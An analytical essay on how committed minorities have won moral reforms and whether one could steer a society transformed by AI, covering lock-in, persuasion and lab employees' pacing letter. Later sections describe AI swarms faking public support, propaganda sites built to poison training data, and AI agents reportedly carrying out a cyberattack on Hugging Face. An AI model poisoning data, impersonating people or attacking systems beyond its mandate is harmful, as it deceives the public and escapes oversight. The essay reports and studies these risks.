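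This is a proposal for how people should settle moral questions, so it gives little evidence about how they have settled them. One commentator in Kitcher's book objects that much moral progress has come through power rather than conversation. Kellogg thinks neither picture explains how opponents come to want something different. His example is Jack Kevorkian, an American doctor who built a device that let patients end their own lives and who was convicted of homicide in 1999 and imprisoned. Kellogg argues that the conflict changed the terms of the debate, and that laws allowing assisted death under certain conditions have since become surprisingly widespread.

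### Contention and its results

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks people can learn from conflict itself. Tam's *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* summarises and criticises her 2014 lecture on British abolition and her related work. Anderson argues that people with unaccountable power confuse what is right with what they want, often without noticing, and that moral argument alone rarely corrects them. Nicolas de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment thinker, believed that human rights ruled out slavery, but he still wanted to free slaves gradually. He imagined that they would take revenge if freed all at once, and that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly.

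Anderson argues that contention, meaning active resistance from demonstrations to rebellion, can succeed where such reasoning fails. It makes a claim harder to ignore and lets people whom others consider unfit for freedom show what they can do. In the French Caribbean and the American South, slaves ran away, broke tools and fought back against violent masters. Authorities responded with concessions such as free Saturday afternoons and a right to complain formally about abuse.

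People can also learn from the results of a change. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) treats the societies that ended slavery as "experiments in living", which test moral principles in practice. Many white abolitionists thought that freed people who refused long hours on plantations were lazy. Anderson replies that they were growing their own food, recovering from injuries and refusing to let white people dominate them again. Anderson argues that in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, the participation of freed people produced freer working conditions than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have.

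Tam objects that this account fits the campaign of 1787 to 1807 poorly. Olaudah Equiano, Ottobah Cugoano and other former slaves formed the Sons of Africa, but most campaigners were white Britons, and Cugoano was unusual in demanding an end to slavery itself. Most of the public also had no moral error to correct. Defenders of the slave trade tended to talk about the economy and avoid questions of justice. Tam thinks the real obstacle was a shared idea of national honour under which people tolerated the trade for the sake of prosperity, and that abolitionists won by making the trade a source of national shame.

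Her objection is stronger for 1807 than for 1833. Animal Charity Evaluators, which studies animal advocacy, reports that before 1807 opponents of abolition talked about slave uprisings far more than supporters did. A later uprising in Demerara, now part of Guyana, failed but eventually made British opinion more favourable to emancipation, and the Jamaican rising had a similar effect.

### Interests

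The end of the slave trade doesn't fit the theory that interests drive moral change, which predicts that a practice will end when it stops benefiting powerful people. The Victorian Web quotes a reviewer who thought that expanding the trade would have served Britain's interests best, and the trade figures support that view. Interests better explain the terms and timing of reform, such as the compensation for slave owners, the end of footbinding in many villages and politicians' late support for women's suffrage.

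Interests therefore explain much about when a change came and who bore the losses, while contention helps explain why people acted on beliefs they had held for years. The role of argument is harder to assess, because it may have most of its effect earlier, when a few people decide what to demand.

*Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023) also offers a way to judge victories like the eugenicists' by how the change came about, without assuming in advance that the result is good. A change deserves more trust if people reached it by reducing bias or learning from experience. Eugenics does badly on this test because its victims had little say. The repeal of Prohibition does better because voters had lived with the ban for more than a decade, although many may have been responding to the Depression.

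### Victims who speak for themselves

Reforms can succeed even when the victims cannot campaign for themselves. Parents stopped binding the feet of girls who were too young to campaign, and many countries have laws protecting children and animals.

Whether the victims have a say seems to matter especially for what a reform contains. Parliament designed apprenticeship without consulting the enslaved people who would have to serve it, and Condorcet drew up his plan for gradual freedom without consulting them either. Victims who gain power can also defend a reform after its first supporters have lost interest, as women can once they have the vote.

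### The campaigns nobody counted

These comparisons rest mostly on famous cases, and nobody has counted the committed minorities that failed. Suppose 1,000 such minorities form and 20 of them win. All 20 winners persist for decades, but so do 882 of the 980 losers. Persistent minorities would then have a 2.2 per cent chance of winning, compared with 2 per cent for minorities in general, but someone who studied only the winners would conclude that persistence explained their success.

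Counting only successes can also make moral change look more contingent than it was. A lasting movement against slavery arose only once, which 80,000 Hours treats as a big clue that abolition was contingent. But few earlier societies had newspapers or an elected parliament to petition. Without knowing how many people tried to start such a movement, and under what conditions, we can't tell whether earlier efforts failed through bad luck or because people lacked these tools.

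The best-known attempt to include failures is the sociologist William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. According to Fuller, Gamson selected the groups at random from hundreds, and 49 per cent won most or all of the new advantages they sought. Because the sample is small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 63 per cent. The sample also excludes groups too poorly organised to leave a record, and a new advantage for a group's members is not necessarily a moral improvement.

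*Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) reviews Gamson's findings and the arguments that followed. Groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, which fits the case of the Anti-Saloon League, and groups that split into factions did worse. *The success of protest groups* (Steedly and Foley, 1979) reanalyses Gamson's 53 groups. Those that threatened to replace or destroy established groups usually failed, which supports the idea that change is hardest when it threatens the powerful. Those with many strong allies tended to do better.

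Researchers disagree more about tactics. Gamson found that groups using violence succeeded more often, but Steedly and Foley found that violence was a weak predictor of success. Giugni describes research in which violent strikes did better than nonviolent ones in France but worse in Italy. Some apparent gains may not last. The sociologists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argue that governments usually withdraw welfare concessions once unrest subsides.

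Even Gamson's sample leaves out movements that never formed. *Movement Emergence and Success* reports on 20 communities facing risky projects, where researchers might have expected considerable opposition. Only one produced a movement, which was short-lived and accounted for 24 of the 28 protests across the 20 communities. A success rate therefore depends heavily on whether researchers start counting when people have a grievance or once they have organised.

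More recent work includes many disappointing campaigns. In *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons (2024) found that protests generated a lot of internet activity but had minimal effects on other outcomes. The exception was the Black Lives Matter protests after the death of George Floyd, which increased both support for the Democratic Party and legislative activity on racial issues. In an earlier version, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, they identified 14 movements from 2017 to 2022 using a database of nearly all American protests. These results are a useful corrective to the famous cases, but they can't rule out slow effects. The paper appeared only seven years after the earliest of these movements, and British abolitionists had won very little in their first seven years.

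Comparing similar campaigns can narrow down the causes of success. *The Efficacy Of Protest* examines four campaigns that one animal rights group in Seattle ran against hunting, circuses, animal experiments and fur shops. The group used similar tactics in similar political conditions, but some campaigns succeeded more than others, so tactics can't be the whole explanation.

It is also hard to know whether a movement caused the change it wanted. In 1995, within weeks of a Greenpeace boycott, Shell abandoned a plan to dispose of its Brent Spar oil rig in the North Sea. Giugni points out that even here someone else, such as a politician, may have changed the company's mind. Kolb adds in *Protest and Opportunities* that parties, the media and public opinion influence political change at the same time as movements do.

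To build a sound dataset, researchers would have to choose campaigns before looking at the results. They could start with every petition sent to a parliament in certain years, for example, and separately sample places where people had a grievance but didn't organise. For each campaign, they would need to record its size, what its members gave up, how many people already agreed with it and how committed its opponents were. They would have to track laws, behaviour and private beliefs separately for decades, including after a victory.

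To find out whether better values have an advantage, researchers would also need to judge each campaign's aims without knowing whether it won, since people tend to approve of changes they grew up with. They would need a large sample. If campaigns with good aims won 60 per cent of the time and others won 50 per cent, a study would need nearly 400 of each for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference.

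## Could a committed few steer a society transformed by AI?

Nobody has shown that good aims give a campaign an advantage, so people who hope for a good future can't assume that the best values will spread by themselves. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether it could be enough for a minority to hold those values. They assume that the best futures are a narrow target, so that only a small range of likely futures would achieve most of the value that is possible. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI.)

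MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that nearly everyone will come to share the right values, even with advice from AI systems that reason about ethics better than people do. People agree today that health and wealth are good, partly because these help with almost any aim. Someone who wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants them to get whatever they prefer can both support building hospitals. If these two could redesign human life completely, they would probably want very different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with modern values will naturally think that history has moved in the right direction.

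They therefore consider a world where only some people work out the right values and want to act on them. They define "some" as a minority of at least about one person in a million, weighted by power. If everyone alive today had equal power, the minimum would be about 8,000 people.

### Bargaining instead of converting

MacAskill and Moorhouse think a group that small might get most of what it wants through moral trade, though they don't expect it to convert everyone else. A moral trade is an exchange that at least one side makes to improve the world by its own standards. They compare the group to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny share of the world's wealth but could acquire most of the coins, because he wants them more than most of their owners do.

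One of their examples, with invented numbers added, shows how far this could go. Suppose people can settle 1,000 galaxies, and a minority owns a thousandth of each. The majority cares only about our own galaxy. The minority wants to create as many happy lives as possible and doesn't mind where. It could trade its thousandth of our galaxy for the majority's share of the other 999. The minority would start with the equivalent of one galaxy and end with 999, and the majority would have everything it wanted.

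This bargain fails if the majority also wants as many galaxies as possible, and the minority then keeps the equivalent of one. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this possibility seriously, because people who are already enormously rich may turn to wants that never run out, such as more monuments to themselves. They guess that if one person in a million is altruistic, altruists would be about one in 100,000 of the people with limitless wants. If those people divided the resources equally, the altruists would get a hundred-thousandth.

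Britain's compensation of slave owners was roughly this kind of bargain, and it shows a weakness of the method. The owners could bargain because they had the power to obstruct emancipation, while the people they had enslaved had no part in the negotiations.

Threats could make bargaining worse than no contact. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless a person who does care hands over resources. People with good values may be less willing to make such threats, and would then lose resources to those who make them. Ordinary moral trade can create a similar problem. One of the essay's examples is paying to set a caged bird free, but a regular buyer gives trappers a reason to catch more birds.

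Concentrated power is another obstacle, because the few people who hold it may all lack the right values. If one person in a million has those values and 1,000 people chosen at random control everything, the chance that at least one of them has those values is about 0.1 per cent. If one person in ten has them, even a ruling group of ten chosen at random would include at least one such person 65 per cent of the time.

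Majority rule does not solve the problem, because a majority can ban something that it doesn't value but a minority values highly. Such a ban could prevent the best futures even if the minority would have paid a lot for permission.

MacAskill used to think the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent. The estimate is an average over possible futures, not the probability that a committed minority will succeed.

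### Rulers who no longer need people

Ordinary people have had some bargaining power over their rulers because the rulers needed them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove this power without any sudden takeover or any plan by the machines.

Governments rely on citizens to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. This has given them reasons to educate people and extend political rights. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of US national income for more than a century. If AI systems did most of the work, much of the money that now goes to workers would go to whoever owned the systems, and governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits.

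Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which get most of their money from sources such as oil. Their rulers can use it to keep the army and the elite loyal, and have less need to answer to taxpayers.

Soldiers and police have also decided the outcome of some protests by refusing to fire. Automated forces might fire whenever ordered to, and automated surveillance could let a government stop protests before they grew. An income from the state could replace lost wages, but it would make people dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

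The strongest reply is that people could act before they lost their leverage. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a long process, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. People who are losing their jobs can still vote to interrupt that progress. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly.

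People can also lose economic importance without losing political power. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians compete for their votes. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Engineers could build military systems that refuse unlawful orders more reliably than frightened conscripts do, if the people paying for the systems wanted that.

These replies give more hope to citizens of established democracies than to people living under dictators, because a dictator would have little reason to build a machine that might refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that elections could continue while the real decisions moved elsewhere, for example if politicians relied on AI systems to write laws that few people understood. Even a large majority of voters might then find it hard to change anything.

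### Minds built not to complain

Enslaved people and women campaigned for themselves, but many future victims may be unable to. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and that chickens can't strike or organise. They also expect that people will be able to design digital minds, computer programs that might have experiences of their own. Designers could make such minds enjoy serving others and never complain, even if their servitude were wrong.

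Complaints would not settle the matter either, because a company could train a program to say that it was suffering or that it was happy. Rebellions in the West Indies were good evidence of what enslaved people wanted because slave owners had tried hard to prevent any uprising. A digital mind's answers would be much weaker evidence if somebody had chosen them in advance.

But the end of footbinding showed that reforms don't always need victims who can speak. Digital minds might also be easier to help than chickens. If treating them well took few resources, MacAskill and Moorhouse think that the few people who cared could bargain for better treatment even if most people were indifferent. Some designers might also create minds that could object, and study them carefully.

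This makes success possible without making it likely. When victims can't resist, their owners lose less by mistreating them. Campaigners would also have to work out which digital minds could suffer, a question nobody needed to settle about women or enslaved people.

### Open institutions and rival states

Committed minorities in the past also benefited from competition between parties and between countries. British suffragists could turn to Labour when the Liberals failed them. Britain's quarrel with its American colonies helped make slavery shameful, and that quarrel arose from circumstances that could have been different.

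In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that this competition could end. He thinks AI systems may begin to improve AI so quickly that a country with a small lead becomes far more powerful than all the others. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that such a country might not need to fight its rivals, because it could outgrow them by claiming unowned resources in the solar system. Those resources could give it a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun.

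Even if rivals survived, they might not compete as they once did. MacAskill describes a world of "defence-dominance", in which territory is much easier to defend than to conquer. Each state could then keep its territory indefinitely, along with whatever values its rulers preferred. People living under a bad government could no longer hope that a foreign power would defeat it.

MacAskill considers a world dictatorship especially dangerous because dictators never have to hear opposing arguments, and people who seek that much power are more likely to be sadistic or narcissistic. He accepts that a dictator could still choose to give up power or think carefully about what is right, but regards this as unlikely.

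Rivalry can prevent moral change as well as encourage it. British planters lost business to foreign producers who kept using slaves, which gave opponents of abolition an argument. AI companies and governments similarly fear that rivals will overtake them if they slow down. One dominant power with good values could enforce them more widely than a divided world could, as the British navy did when it ended the slave trade to Brazil.

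Open institutions also still exist. Wiblin reports that the Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and thinks concern about AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash against the governing party. Voters can therefore still punish a government over AI, although this doesn't show that they would choose the best policies.

### Time to try again

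Lock-in is a state in which values or institutions become extremely hard to change for a very long time. Abolitionists could lose repeatedly and try again because another parliament would always follow. After lock-in, a minority that had lost might not get another chance.

MacAskill describes how a government could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person, to preserve a constitution. The government would train a system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then give it authority over automated soldiers and police. It would store copies of the system in several places in case somebody destroyed one, and periodically reload the original to check that newer versions had kept its goals.

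Prohibition was in the US Constitution, but the government hired too few people to enforce it and millions of drinkers ignored it. A constitution with automated enforcement would not have that weakness. A government might not need much enforcement, because it could design digital citizens who approved of it. Rulers who no longer aged could also stay in power instead of handing it to successors who might not share their values.

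A government would not need all these technologies at the start. If it were secure for ten years, it could use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, and then use those twenty years to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The idea depends on the risk of failure falling over time. Suppose a regime has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, the first period lasts ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. The regime has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, and it will almost certainly fall eventually. But if the 10 per cent risk halves in each new period, the regime has an 81 per cent chance of never falling.

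Losing even a few decades would matter to reformers. An opportunity with a 5 per cent chance of arising each year is very likely to arise within fifty years, but has only a 40 per cent chance of arising within ten. A movement as determined as the British abolitionists could therefore run out of time before its opportunity arose.

MacAskill is not confident that lock-in will happen. He expects events this century to settle about a third of the present uncertainty about the value of the future, leaving most of it unresolved. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds his arguments surprisingly robust but suggests many of the actions he proposes may have no effect. History also gives reasons for doubt, since many rulers have expected their systems to last far longer than they did, although none of those rulers could copy loyal officials or live indefinitely.

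Lock-in could help a minority with good values as well as defeat it. To steer society reliably, a minority needs its victory to last, and a locked-in victory could last longer than any in history. But lock-in would also preserve the winners' mistakes. If the abolitionists of 1807 had locked in their values, they would have preserved their contempt for African cultures along with their opposition to the slave trade.

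### Persuasion for hire

AI could also let small groups hold many conversations at once, which earlier campaigners could not do. Thomas Clarkson, for example, had to travel thousands of miles to win support.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive such conversations are. People in Britain rated their agreement with a political policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

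The systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. An AI restricted to short replies at human speed did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, but accurate claims were not clearly more persuasive than inaccurate ones. People with a good cause can therefore use this method, but being right gives them little advantage.

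Another experiment tested whether people would act. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI by about 21 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect. Repeated conversations might preserve the change, but that would favour whoever could reach people most often.

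A small charity might benefit greatly from cheap expert persuasion, but its richer opponents could buy the same service. Each conversation in the experiments also had only one persuader, whereas voters in a real campaign hear from several sides. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies supplying these AI systems could decide which positions the systems will argue for. Those companies would then have great influence even if all campaigners had equal access.

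### Artificial supporters

A minority could also make itself look larger than it is. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that keep stable identities, coordinate with one another and adapt to how people respond. One operator could run thousands of fake personas with different writing styles and interests. If many of them seemed to agree independently, real users might mistake their agreement for public opinion.

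Surprisingly few committed people might be enough if artificial accounts joined their side. In an online community of 1,000 people, 50 committed members make up 5 per cent. Adding 267 artificial accounts that took the same side would raise the committed share of all accounts to 25 per cent, about the share that overturned an established name in the naming experiments. Human participants in those experiments could not tell which players were working for the researchers.

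A rival group of 50 could add 267 accounts of its own, and each side would then have about 21 per cent of the accounts. In the simulations where two committed groups were the same size, neither could win over a majority. Both groups would have filled the community with invented members for little gain. A name in a game is also much easier to change than a belief about politics, so even an unopposed swarm might achieve less than calculated.

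Earlier influence operations are another reason for caution. Schroeder and colleagues report that when Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to influence Americans on Twitter in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its posts. Researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Swarms could be cheaper and more convincing than the people who wrote those posts, but most of the harms their article describes are predictions.

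According to the article, honest campaigners may do worse in this contest because they are less willing to impersonate people or exploit fear, and social media often spreads posts that make people angry. Swarms could be particularly useful to governments that want to frighten dissidents, since a few thousand abusive accounts might drive a person out of public life.

Artificial supporters could make a real majority harder to reveal. When men in Riyadh learned how many others supported women working outside the home, they could act on the figure because they believed it. If people suspect that online support is fake, they may dismiss evidence that most of their neighbours privately agree with them. Trustworthy polls would become more valuable to reformers, although they would also show when reformers were few.

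### Values written into models

Changing a widely used model might have more influence than arguing with people one at a time. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, and a small number of employees decide how those chatbots should behave. A committed minority within one company could therefore influence more conversations than any historical movement. It would not have full control, because populations of AI agents can develop preferences that their developers neither intended nor noticed.

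Outsiders can try to change models too. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which repeats the same articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. The network seems to be aimed mainly at the programs that collect text for training AI. If a model learns from enough of these articles, it may repeat their claims to people who have never seen the websites. The network is good evidence that propagandists are trying this method, but it doesn't show how well it works.

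Governments have more direct ways to apply pressure. After Anthropic refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies urged their employers to resist similar pressure. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. One company's refusal may achieve little if its customer can go to a competitor.

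Future models could influence values for longer than today's models do, especially if they help train their successors or enforce laws. Early decisions about them would then be unusually important, and every group that wanted its own values to last would want to influence those decisions, including groups that considered the current developers' values terrible.

### Pacing the Frontier

The people who build AI systems have power similar to that of soldiers who can refuse to fire, because their employers can't yet do without them. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace.

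An early copy listed 1,171 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines. The number had reached 1,324 by the start of August (Willison, 2026). The signatories are a tiny share of the population, but few other people know as much about these systems or would be as hard to replace.

The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not demand an immediate slowdown. Their statement drew attention to the risk, but they did not threaten to stop work, which was the strongest form of pressure they had.

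Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why AI companies were unlikely to slow down by themselves. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both cooperated. A company gains a lead if it keeps going while its competitors pause, and falls behind if it pauses alone.

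In the naming game, once enough players used the new name, the others gained by using it too. But if AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, each has as much reason to keep racing after the others stop as it had before. No number of companies stopping voluntarily would then tip the rest, and they would need an enforceable agreement. Their incentives to race might be weaker than this, since a company's leaders also lose if its systems cause a catastrophe.

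The companies' response was encouraging. In its endorsement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that the company hoped to help develop the means. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX joined the call the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei's first step was to let independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's.

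The letter may not deserve much of the credit. A week before it was published, OpenAI had revealed that its own agents were behind the cyberattack on Hugging Face. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and Amodei also cited it. The employees may have been ready to use an opportunity they had not created, as the abolitionists were in 1806. It is too early to tell how much difference their preparation made.

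Even willing companies have trouble making an agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a joint promise to slow down could look like an illegal agreement between competitors to restrict output. The companies would be safer if the government were involved, as the signatories had requested.

They had made little visible progress with the government by early November. Wiblin describes President Trump as strongly opposed to pacing and to binding rules on AI. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* reports that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", whose head is responsible for planning for threats from AI. But the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the federal centre that assesses AI models had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

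The new Congress may be more sympathetic. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House of Representatives, and the Democrats won 56 seats and at least 250. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections, could attract enough support from both parties.

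People who disagree with the signatories can write open letters too. Willison describes an earlier letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If such models became powerful enough, they could make a coordinated slowdown harder, because no company could withdraw them. Both groups could believe they were protecting the public.

Employees may also have little time left to use their power. If companies automate AI research, as the statement warns, they will depend less on the people who signed it, and a later letter could have less effect even with twice as many names.

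### Ten corrections

Winning on one moral issue might not be enough to bring about one of the best futures. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people would have to agree on most or all of the major moral questions to get there, including how to treat animals and digital minds, and whether it is good to create more happy people.

Suppose, for illustration, that a good future requires ten separate moral corrections, and that a committed minority has an 80 per cent chance of achieving each one. That would be impressive, since only about half of the protest groups in Gamson's sample won most or all of what they sought. But the chance of achieving all ten would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of achieving all ten, the minority would need a chance of nearly 98 per cent on each.

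This calculation assumes that success or failure on one correction doesn't change the chance of success on another, but real causes influence one another. People who later campaigned for women's votes learned how to organise in the movement against slavery, and free debate makes many reforms easier. If the ten corrections always succeeded or failed together, the chance of achieving them all would be 80 per cent.

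In a less extreme and more plausible example, society has a 75 per cent chance of staying open, in which case each correction succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Otherwise it becomes repressive, and each correction succeeds 35 per cent of the time. Each correction still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance of achieving all ten is 45 per cent, compared with 11 per cent if they were independent. The chance that at least half of them fail also rises, from 3 to 23 per cent, because a turn to repression can defeat many reforms at once.

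Some causes compete instead. They may need the same volunteers and money, or one victory may provoke a backlash against the next campaign. If exactly two of the ten corrections failed every time, and each was equally likely to fail, each would still have an 80 per cent chance of success, but achieving all ten would be impossible.

The result also depends on how many of the ten corrections are needed. If any eight were enough, a minority with an 80 per cent chance on each would succeed about 68 per cent of the time, again assuming independence.

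Repeated attempts would help even more. With two independent attempts at each correction, the chance of achieving all ten would be 66 per cent, and with three it would be 92 per cent. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, because whatever defeated the first may also defeat the second. The British abolitionists lost for years to much the same opponents in Parliament, and won after the government changed.
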